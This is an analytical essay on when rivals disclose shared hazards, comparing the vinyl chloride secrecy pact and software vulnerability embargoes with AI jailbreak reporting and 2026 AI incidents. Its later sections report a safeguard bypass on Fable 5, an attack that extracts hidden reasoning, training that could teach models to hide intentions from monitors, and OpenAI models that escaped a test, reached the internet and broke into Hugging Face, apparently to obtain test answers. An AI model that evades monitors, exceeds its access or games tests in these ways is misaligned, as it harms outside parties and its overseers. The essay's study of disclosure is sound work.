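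In March 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA programme had received at least 1.1 million reports since 2016. The reports covered about 100 kinds of device, including surgical staplers and breathing machines. Some described serious injuries, though makers still had to report deaths publicly. A recent head of the FDA had not known that the programme existed, according to its article *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*.

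The FDA closed it that June and released the old reports. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* puts the total at more than 6 million between 1999 and 2019. Breast implants accounted for more than 350,000.

Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, defended the programme's purpose in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, writing that summaries of familiar problems had freed reviewers to look for new ones. Shuren added that since 2017 makers had also had to post the number of events publicly. Such reports can be duplicated, incomplete or wrong, so the 6 million reports cannot be taken as a count of injuries.

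More seriously, the exemptions could make comparisons between devices misleading. The FDA had granted 108 of them to individual manufacturers for particular devices. Someone searching MAUDE could have found few injuries for an exempt maker and many for a rival that reported each one, and concluded that the first maker's device was safer. This hid the pattern of injuries from the public, although the companies had concealed nothing from the regulator and nothing suggests that they had agreed among themselves. A law on AI incidents that sent reports only to a government office could have the same effect.

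### The vinyl chloride agreement

Manufacturers make PVC, a common plastic, from vinyl chloride gas. In the early 1970s American factories could legally expose workers to air containing 500 parts per million (ppm) of the gas. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, traces how the evidence of cancer emerged. In 1970 the Italian doctor Pierluigi Viola reported tumours in rats that had breathed 30,000 ppm. Four European producers then helped pay for much larger experiments by Cesare Maltoni in Bologna. By late 1972 Maltoni had found cancers in animals at 250 ppm, half the American limit.

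The American companies were planning their own research through their trade association, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, and wanted to see Maltoni's results. They got access in October 1972 by promising secrecy. According to company papers published on PBS's *The Program*, recipients had to hold the information "strictly in confidence" until the European sponsors specifically consented to its release. When the two sides met in Washington that November, a representative of the British company ICI refused to discuss the findings until everyone had cleared the tables of paper, so that nobody could take notes.

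Under the agreement, an American company needed permission from its European competitors to warn its own workers about Maltoni's results. The results were preliminary, and scientists often keep results confidential before publication. But the agreement differed from an embargo in the sense used earlier because it had no fixed end, publishing the findings would not have helped anyone cause harm, and workers went on breathing the gas in the meantime.

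The companies also discussed their potential liability if the hazard became known. In February 1973 a Union Carbide employee wrote that compensation laws limited a company's liability to its workers, but that selling vinyl chloride as an aerosol propellant, in products such as hairspray, carried "essentially unlimited liability to the entire U.S. population". Members of the association considered leaving the aerosol market, which was small. They worried that discouraging the use too insistently would draw attention to conditions in the factories, but some quietly left the market.

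### What the government heard

In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that researches workplace hazards, publicly requested information on vinyl chloride and 22 other hazards. The association decided to brief NIOSH. A May 1973 paper advises that the association's members "should not volunteer reference to the European project", though they could not deny knowing about it if asked.

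Union Carbide's *Manufacturing Chemists Association Vinyl Chloride Research Projects* (1973), an internal account of the planning meeting, describes a chairman from Dow pressing ICI's David Duffield hard for permission to use the European data. Those present noted that an earlier letter from the association "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the information never reached the public or the government. They also cut a recommended limit of 50 ppm from the briefing, because the government tended to reduce such figures tenfold, and removed all references to aerosols at the insistence of Union Carbide and Allied Chemical.

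Accounts of the briefing itself, on July 17, 1973, conflict:

- Soffritti and colleagues, who rely on the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, write that the companies mentioned Viola's tumours at 30,000 ppm but not Maltoni's at 250.
- Best (1973), in *Vinyl Chloride Research Program*, recorded the opposite. In these confidential notes by the association's secretary, a NIOSH scientist asks about the European study and Duffield gives 250 ppm as the lowest level at which tumours had appeared.
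- In 1974 NIOSH staff could not confirm this from their own notes or memories. One official wrote that, as best he could determine, nobody at the agency had known of the findings before January 22 of that year.
- Jones (1977), in *Worker Exposure to Vinyl Chloride in Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride Production*, a NIOSH report, states that the association did tell the agency in July 1973 about animal tumours in a European study. It gives no concentration.

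Best circulated the notes within three days, long before anyone disputed the meeting, so they are hard to dismiss. But the companies had already worried about looking like conspirators, which gave them a reason to want a record that they had told the government. NIOSH most likely learned that the European animals had developed tumours and heard the figure of 250 ppm once, in answer to a question. Duffield also told the agency that there was no reason so far to suspect a threat to human health.

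If so, the companies made a weak disclosure to a regulator and none to workers or the public. This helped the companies, as two days later a Union Carbide employee reported that the chances of "precipitous action by NIOSH" had fallen materially.

### What broke the silence

Maltoni had presented early results at a scientific meeting in Bologna in April 1973, but regulators don't seem to have noticed. The silence ended on January 22, 1974, when the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich told NIOSH that three employees at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. It issued a press release the next day. John Creech, a doctor who examined the plant's workers, had identified the cases. The whole country had only 20 to 30 cases of this cancer a year, so several at one plant were unlikely to be a coincidence.

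Goodrich disclosed the deaths without being forced to by a rival or a leak. Soffritti and colleagues believe that Maltoni's findings influenced the decision, since Goodrich knew that the same cancer had appeared in his animals. That knowledge would also have made silence more damaging to the company if the deaths had come out later.

Other companies' cases followed quickly. The Environmental Law Reporter (1975) lists a fifth death at Goodrich in February, one at Union Carbide six days later and three at Goodyear in March, with the total reaching 13 by May. Doctors now knew what to look for, which is a simpler explanation for this run of announcements than theories of industry-wide disclosure, though those theories would also predict it. In April the government cut the workplace limit from 500 ppm to 50, and a limit of 1 ppm took effect a year later.

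The companies greatly overestimated how much disclosing the hazard would cost them. Soffritti and colleagues report industry forecasts of up to $90 billion and two million lost jobs from the 1 ppm limit, while a later analysis put the cost of compliance at $278 million. The forecasts were partly a bargaining tactic, so they may exaggerate what executives expected. But a company that expected even a fraction of those losses would have seen far more reason to stay silent than the facts justified.

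### The historians' dispute

The public learned of the secrecy agreement decades later, through a lawsuit. The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History* describes how a Louisiana lawyer representing a chemical worker's widow obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of documents from 30 companies and their association. Markowitz and Rosner used them in *Deceit and Denial* (2002), which argues that the industry deliberately hid the danger. Markowitz later testified as an expert for people suing the companies.

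The companies hired another historian, Philip Scranton, who wrote a 41-page critique accusing Markowitz and Rosner of quoting selectively, oversimplifying, and breaching professional ethics, partly because they had suggested reviewers for their book and knew who the reviewers were. The companies also subpoenaed five of the scholars who had reviewed the book for its publisher. The American Historical Association's vice president for research saw no violation of its standards. Markowitz and Rosner replied, in History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, that the companies were using the normal untidiness of history to manufacture doubt.

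Both sides had a stake in the litigation, and the ethics charges have no bearing on what the companies knew in 1972. The documents support the central claim that competitors agreed in writing to keep evidence of cancer confidential. However, Best's notes contradict the claim that NIOSH heard nothing about the findings at 250 ppm. The documents also give less support to the book's use of "Evidence of an Illegal Conspiracy by Industry" as a chapter title, because the people who used that phrase in 1973 were giving a reason to tell the government.

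Scranton also objected to the word "industry" because, he argued, there were only individual companies. Markowitz and Rosner answered that the companies had formed an association to speak for them all. The papers partly support both views. The companies signed the same promise, but Dow pushed for permission to break it, while Union Carbide worked to keep hairspray out of the briefing.

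## Software vulnerabilities and reports of AI flaws

Software companies often face a deadline for publication, which the vinyl chloride agreement did not impose. A researcher who finds a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) tells the companies responsible and sets a date for publishing the details. AI developers have adopted parts of this system for some flaws, mostly without the deadline.

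### How coordinated disclosure works

Security specialists call the practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. When several vendors (makers of software or hardware) share a flaw, it has five steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw to a vendor or an independent coordinator.
2. The coordinator forwards the report to every vendor it believes is affected.
3. Everyone who has the report keeps it confidential for a set period, the embargo.
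4. The vendors write fixes and try to release them together.
5. The coordinator or the finder publishes the flaw, even if some vendors have no fix yet.

Vendors that share a flaw try to release their fixes together because attackers can learn what was wrong from a patch, the corrected code. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, has seen attackers do this quickly, even when the vendor tried to withhold the details. The first vendor to patch a shared flaw can therefore expose its rivals' customers. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws that affected several vendors' products and found that the median gap between the first patch and the last ranged from 35 days to more than a year.

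The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken reports since 1988. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendors have a fix. It negotiates with vendors over timing and will print their objections to its assessment, but it makes the final decision. A vendor can't delay publication by ignoring CERT/CC's messages, because CERT/CC tells vendors that it generally counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact them.

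Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability. If a vendor releases a fix in that time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install it. If the vendor has no fix by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details that day.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| Extra time | Negotiable, and longer if a technical standard has to change | 14 days, if the fix will be ready by then |
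| Attackers already using the flaw | Probably publishes sooner | 7 days |
| Who gets the details early | Affected vendors and trusted parties who can help with a fix | Normally only the vendor responsible |

### Why vendors respond to a deadline

In the earlier example with A and B, a fix lowered a company's publicity loss from 10 to 4. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, having a fix ready saves an expected 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, leaving aside the cover-up penalty. Once an outsider has set a publication date, the fix saves the full 6. A fix that costs 3 is therefore worth the money only if there is a deadline.

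The deadline also weakens both reasons for joint silence. A and B can no longer prevent the common loss by saying nothing, and neither has to speak first if the outsider names them both on the same day. But no outsider can set a deadline for a flaw that only A and B know about from their own tests.

Project Zero adopted deadlines after letting vendors choose the timing for more than a decade, during which many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them before it made them public. Vendors had missed the deadline for 298 flaws since February 2015, when Project Zero began allowing two extra weeks, and had fixed 238 of those within the extra time. This pattern is consistent with vendors planning their work around the deadline.

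Google Project Zero also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team that set the deadlines chose these examples, and software companies were improving their security for other reasons too. None of the figures comes from comparing similar flaws reported with and without a deadline.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) come closer to such a comparison in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They estimated that public disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 4% chance of releasing a patch each week, disclosure would raise it to 10% and shorten the average wait from 25 weeks to 10. This estimate is for actual publication, but the threat of publication should work in the same direction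 when vendors believe it. They have good reason to believe Project Zero, which lists only 10 exceptions to its deadlines in 2,103 cases.

*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that differed in how many vendors had them. Vendors patched faster when they shared a flaw with competitors, and also when they shared it with companies in other markets. A likely explanation for the second effect is that any vendor's patch reveals the flaw in everyone else's product, so each additional vendor makes waiting riskier. Competition for customers can't explain it, because these companies sell in different markets.

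Such data include only flaws that eventually became public, so they would omit any flaw that every vendor successfully hid, even though the pattern appears to show the opposite of joint silence. Competition also may not always speed up patching. Browser makers' records from 2009 to 2018 suggest that vendors patched more promptly in more concentrated markets, although the benefit weakened when one vendor became too dominant.

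### Spectre and Meltdown

The longest exception on Project Zero's list is for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processors. Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but the discarded work leaves traces from which another program may be able to read passwords and other secrets. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, while Spectre affected those of Intel, AMD and Arm because all three companies used the same technique.

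Project Zero told the three companies about the flaws on June 1, 2017, and the public learned of them 216 days later, on January 3, 2018. The delay was more than twice the normal limit, and it would have lasted another six days if press speculation had not forced an early announcement.

The information spread unevenly in the meantime:

- Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and some Linux developers knew early enough to prepare fixes. According to press reports, Intel also told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba.
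- The US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Intel told members of Congress that it had seen no sign of attackers using them.
- The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, and many smaller cloud companies also heard too late to prepare.

Critics objected that Chinese companies had heard about the vulnerabilities before the American government did, so Chinese intelligence might have heard too. Smaller cloud companies complained that they had to protect their customers in a hurry while their largest competitors already had fixes, so the embargo gave an advantage to the companies inside it.

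The rivals had a good reason to stay quiet together for so long, but their choice of whom to tell is much harder to justify. The fixes required deep changes to operating systems, and some early fixes slowed computers down or made them restart unexpectedly. Publishing after 90 days would have exposed nearly every computer user to a flaw that vendors could not yet repair.

Google Project Zero now declines by default to share its reports with third parties, even when the flaw affects them. It has found that sharing under embargo leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

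### Telling an embargo from concealment

An embargo looks the same from the outside as an agreement to hide a flaw, because in both cases competitors know about a danger and say nothing. Four conditions distinguish the two, and each prevents one way a reasonable delay could become concealment.

- The silence has a fixed end. Otherwise the companies can always find a reason to wait a little longer.
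- Someone outside the companies controls the date. A company that would lose from publication can't be relied on to choose it fairly.
- The companies are working on a fix. If they aren't, the delay does nothing for the people at risk.
- Every affected party that could fix the flaw or protect its users has been told. Otherwise the silence protects some users and leaves others exposed.

The vinyl chloride agreement failed all four conditions. The Spectre and Meltdown embargo came closer to meeting them. The companies were working on fixes and had a planned disclosure date, although that date came after a long extension. Project Zero was outside the chip makers but belonged to Google, whose own services were affected, so the embargo only partly met the second condition. It clearly failed the fourth.

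The fourth condition conflicts with keeping the secret. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. But recipients don't all need the same information. A company writing a fix needs the technical details, while a company waiting for that fix may only need to know that it is coming.

Project Zero has been testing a version of this since July 2025. It often reports flaws in chips and other components, and phone makers can be slow to add the chip maker's fix to their own products. Willis (2025) announced that, under the trial, Project Zero would publish the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of each report. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these reports, includes an October 30, 2026 report about Apple's macOS with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

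A public notice about a software flaw lets anyone see that details are being withheld and when they should be released. It gives attackers little information, because all complex software has flaws. For a shared failure mode in AI, a similar notice could name the developers who were told and the publication date, without describing the flaw.

### Where AI reports go

A researcher who finds a flaw in several AI models has no obvious place to report it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 questions. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

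The developers' forms accept reports only about their own AI systems. Eight of the 12 reporting systems, including three run by AI developers, provide for coordination with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, although companies could be sharing reports privately.

Jailbreaks are even harder to report. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a definite way to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. SpaceXAI instead directs people to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model would give detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received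 only an automated reply.

### When a researcher may not warn the second developer

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounty programmes that pay researchers for reporting jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find the terms unclear on whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one company may then tell another whose model has the same weakness.

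The danger of publishing a working jailbreak is no reason to keep it from another developer that needs to fix it. Suppose a jailbreak works on the models of developers A and B, and a researcher reports it to A under a confidentiality agreement. A fixes its model, but B's users remain exposed. B isn't concealing the flaw, since it doesn't know about it. A may not have meant to conceal it either, but its contract keeps the information from B just as a deliberate decision to stay quiet would.

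Anthropic has shown that looser terms are possible. After the dispute over Fable 5, the company opened a separate programme for reporting jailbreaks that make the model help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. The programme pays nothing, so researchers who want a bounty still have to accept the stricter terms of other programmes.

| Arrangement | When the silence ends | Who controls the date | May other affected developers hear? |
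|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Normally after 45 days | CERT/CC | Yes, CERT/CC tells them |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties | No fixed end | The developer | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | After the researcher and Anthropic coordinate timing | No independent party | Yes, the researcher may tell them |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, since weapons jailbreaks are hardly less serious than cyber ones. Anthropic's ban on disclosure also covers flaws it has already repaired, which weakens the possible defence that details of a weapons jailbreak are more dangerous to release.

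### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Developers also grade the reports they receive, often against criteria they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its model resisted outside testers has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor, and one developer may treat a finding as severe while another barely cares about it. If companies that share a flaw can each call it minor, they can stay silent about it without feeling that they are hiding anything important.

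Shared scales for grading the severity of flaws would make concealment harder. Anthropic has published one for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar scales for other dangers, detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. They also want companies to publish how often their leadership overrules an independent grader.

They also suspect that fear of lawsuits leads developers to leave some reports unanswered. As evidence of this fear, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm caused by frontier AI. OpenAI later retreated from that support. The testimony shows concern about lawsuits, but it doesn't show that any company ignored a jailbreak report because of them. A safety team with too many messages would also leave some reports unanswered.

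Barton-Cooper and Gleave find jailbreaks professionally, and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so they would benefit from better treatment of outside testers. Readers can easily check their account of the published terms, but their explanations for companies' motives are more speculative.

### Google's objection

Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", in words quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both tools, a thumbs-down button with a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works, and neither comes with a guarantee that anyone will act on the report.

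Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be partly right. A developer can block a known method fairly quickly, but making models resist every future method is an unsolved research problem.

Even if every repair took years, Google's objection would be a better argument for a longer embargo than for having no proper channel. CERT/CC already allows extra time when a fix requires changing a standard. Google's own Project Zero team applies its 90-day rule to hardware makers, though it accepts that their products can be very hard to repair. It made an exception for Spectre and Meltdown because 90 days was clearly too short.

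Some software disclosure practices transfer badly to jailbreaks. Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed vulnerability gives attackers little help, because they usually need considerable skill and further work to turn it into an attack. A jailbreak, however, can be text that anyone can paste into a chatbot. At the disclosure deadline, a coordinator could announce the flaw but withhold the text until it no longer works.

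Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that non-disclosure agreements still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but that researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once and set the embargo. They also want developers to make more use of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which some already share information.

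### One report to many developers

*FLARE-AI*, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built in response to their survey, is meant to help people report a flaw to everyone who needs to know. The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of such material go to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Only six questions are compulsory, but a detailed report can include up to 30.

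The system then produces a machine-readable report in a standard format. The reporter can keep it private or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. When the report names a model, the system suggests which developers and other organisations should receive it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design.

In the game between A and B, each company knew that the other had found the flaw. In practice, A may not know whether B has heard about it, and may hope that B never will. If a reporter sends both companies the same report simultaneously and lists the recipients, each knows that the other has been told. The reporter can also keep a dated copy. Neither company could then easily claim ignorance if the flaw later became public, so the expected penalty for a cover-up would rise.

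*FLARE-AI* has no deadline of its own and doesn't store the reports, so it can't publish one that developers ignore. It can send a report to CERT/CC, which does set deadlines but may decline a case. It also can't release a researcher from a non-disclosure agreement. Longpre and colleagues have tested early versions with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

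### A flaw that three providers shared

A case from 2026 shows how several developers can learn of a shared flaw without a formal coordinator. Many AI models reason in writing before they answer, and developers usually hide that reasoning from customers. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, published in May, the cryptographer Green (2026) described weaknesses in how OpenAI and Anthropic protected this reasoning.

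Green had first reported them through both companies' bug bounties. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the results, and Green's test programs reached the company too late to change its answer. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable, since he had not found a way to do much harm. He took the two replies as permission to publish but still urged both companies to improve the protection.

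Other researchers then turned the idea into a working attack. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that it could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Before publishing in August, the researchers gave the technical details to those three companies, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers later found that the same attack no longer worked.

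The first response looks more like a misjudgment of severity than concealment, because Green had offered no practical attack and had himself rated the problem as modest. It mattered that he could publish after the companies declined to act. Project Zero likewise makes a report public when a vendor decides not to fix the flaw. If Green had signed terms like those of the weapons bounties, he would have needed the companies' consent to publish, and the later researchers, who built on his post, might never have looked into the problem.

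Publishing the attack also put users at risk, because it still worked in early July. For at least a month, anyone who read Green's post could have tried to build it, and Google's customers were exposed to a weakness that Green had reported only to Google's two rivals.

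## What AI developers have disclosed and what followed

In 2026 AI developers admitted several failures that their rivals shared. Three of these episodes test different parts of the game between A and B. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported a training mistake that outsiders could hardly have found. The US government restricted one company's models over a weakness that the company considered common to the whole industry. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, other developers had to decide whether to look for similar incidents of their own and whether to report any they found.

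### Grading the reasoning by accident

Developers read their models' written reasoning, or "chain of thought", for signs of misbehaviour. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often another model, scores each attempt at a task. If the grader sees the reasoning as well as the result, a model that writes "I will fake this test" may get a lower score. It can then learn to fake the test without writing down the thought. For this reason, OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning directly.

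Anthropic was the first to report that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April, to grading in about 8% of training episodes. It disclosed this in a risk update on the model. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, notes that the same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had also disclosed a separate, much smaller error in Opus 4.6. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, was exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to prevent this.

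OpenAI later disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) that a new automated system had found that graders saw the models' reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. In the worst-affected models, this involved under 3.8% of samples. The newer GPT-5.5 was unaffected.

We can be confident that Anthropic reported the error before OpenAI did, because Redwood's critique of Anthropic applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in avoiding it. It is less clear whether Anthropic's report prompted OpenAI's. OpenAI credits its automated scan, and there seems to be no public evidence of why it built the scan when it did, though a mistake at a rival with similar methods would have been a good reason to check.

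Before publishing its report on accidentally grading models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the mistake probably did little damage. OpenAI's main evidence was that graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that didn't, and that a measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on that measure. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

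A very small effect on each score could still add up. The reviewer guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking might have trained on ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process). The affected grader handled about 1.5% of the training episodes. If the reasoning changed even 1% of that grader's scores, the changed scores would cover 1.5 billion tokens, perhaps enough to teach the model to stop mentioning something it already rarely mentioned. The reviewer gives roughly a 3% chance that the training suppressed such evidence of bad goals.

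OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing how much reinforcement learning it used, but that figure is commercially sensitive. It added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publication. The reviewer still warns that the post is "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure people.

In the game between A and B, companies stay silent when exposure is unlikely. Here, companies disclosed a mistake that only an employee could easily have exposed. The simplest explanation is that admitting it did them little harm. Suppose the common loss is 1 instead of 10 and the first-discloser penalty is also 1, while the cover-up penalty stays at 20. A company then loses 2 if it discloses alone and 21 if it stays silent and is exposed, so it discloses if the chance of exposure is above about 0.1. Few customers choose a chatbot by how its developer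 graded its reasoning, and Redwood described such failures as mostly embarrassing for now. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what the companies would do about a flaw that threatened their sales.

Anthropic was treated more harshly than OpenAI, which looks like a small-scale penalty for disclosing first. Redwood's headline referred to Anthropic's "inadequate processes", while OpenAI received praise for a success it turned out not to have had. But Anthropic had also made the mistake more than once, and OpenAI's report came with more evidence that the damage was small. Redwood thanked both companies for being open, and that credit may matter to companies that recruit safety researchers.

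Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI don't appear to have published comparable reports. They may have avoided the mistake or never checked for it, and a developer that never tried to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning might not consider it a mistake. Anthropic has kept reporting problems. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists further exposure of reasoning to graders, training on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

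### One company's models go offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive work. Amazon reported a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and within three days of the release that report had led to the government order described earlier.

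The export control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order covered only foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, and did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

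Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter cited national security without giving details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about the bypass.

The government still has a reasonable case. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a flaw in the safeguards might have given anyone access to those abilities. On June 12, officials could not know how serious the flaw was. A temporary restriction gave them time to find out, and they lifted it within three weeks. This is a reconstruction of what officials may have thought, but the argument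 doesn't depend on whether the particular results in Amazon's report were dangerous.

Those results do seem to have been minor. Amazon's report included one demonstration of an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), rival models and older, less capable Claude models could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

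In its defence, Anthropic says that other models gave the same answers without anyone bypassing their safeguards. This suggests that the answers were fairly harmless, not that rivals had the same flaw. Anthropic also says that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind, and that no developer can yet build one without them. If the second claim is right, imperfect safeguards are a shared failure mode, and the government penalised one company for it.

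Such a penalty changes the incentive to disclose. Suppose A now thinks there is a one-in-four chance that revealing the flaw will lead the government to suspend A's model, a loss of 20. That adds an expected loss of 5 to disclosure, but its effect depends on which companies face this risk.

| Who risks suspension | Loss from disclosing alone | Loss if outsiders expose the flaw | Chance of exposure above which joint silence fails |
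|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 | 30 | 0.53 |
| Only a company that discloses alone | 21 | 30 | 0.70 |
| A lone discloser and an exposed company | 21 | 35 | 0.60 |
| Only an exposed company | 16 | 35 | 0.46 |

If a company expects the government to suspend whichever model it hears about first, the first-discloser penalty rises from 6 to 11 and silence becomes much more stable. Even if the government treated companies that came forward the same as those exposed by outsiders, silence would be somewhat safer than before. The suspension encourages disclosure only if companies believe coming forward protects them.

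The Fable 5 case doesn't show how the government would treat a developer that disclosed a flaw itself, because Amazon found the bypass and the government acted on Amazon's report, not on a disclosure by Anthropic. Anthropic had said at launch that its safeguards would not be perfect, but this gave it no visible protection. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases by all frontier developers, and it later asked for rules that apply equally to all of them.

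The episode can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that outside exposure works. A company with the skill and access to test Fable 5 found a weakness within three days of its release. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to report significant jailbreaks to it. If companies conclude that outsiders will find their flaws quickly, the chance of exposure in the game rises. An increase from 0.2 to 0.65 would make joint silence unstable in every row of the table except the second.

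Both effects are probably real, and we don't know which is larger. The improvements also had a downside, since the new classifier wrongly blocks more harmless programming requests. Some of the burden fell on rivals too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers in general to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

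Anthropic's shared scale for grading jailbreaks, a later development, could make shared flaws easier to dismiss. The scale has four criteria: how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if widely available tools, including other AI models, already offer the same capability. This is sensible when the other models are weak and the capability is harmless. But if one jailbreak worked on every leading model, each developer could cite the others to justify a lower score for its own case.

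### What the victim published, and what OpenAI knew

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The models got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face didn't yet know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the model was its own.

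The technical report that OpenAI published afterwards shows how hard it can be to pin down when a company "knew":

- By May 26 an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27 a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the internal network. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On July 5 responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and restricted it, and the tests resumed two days later.
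- On July 19 another alert started the investigation that connected OpenAI to Hugging Face the next day.

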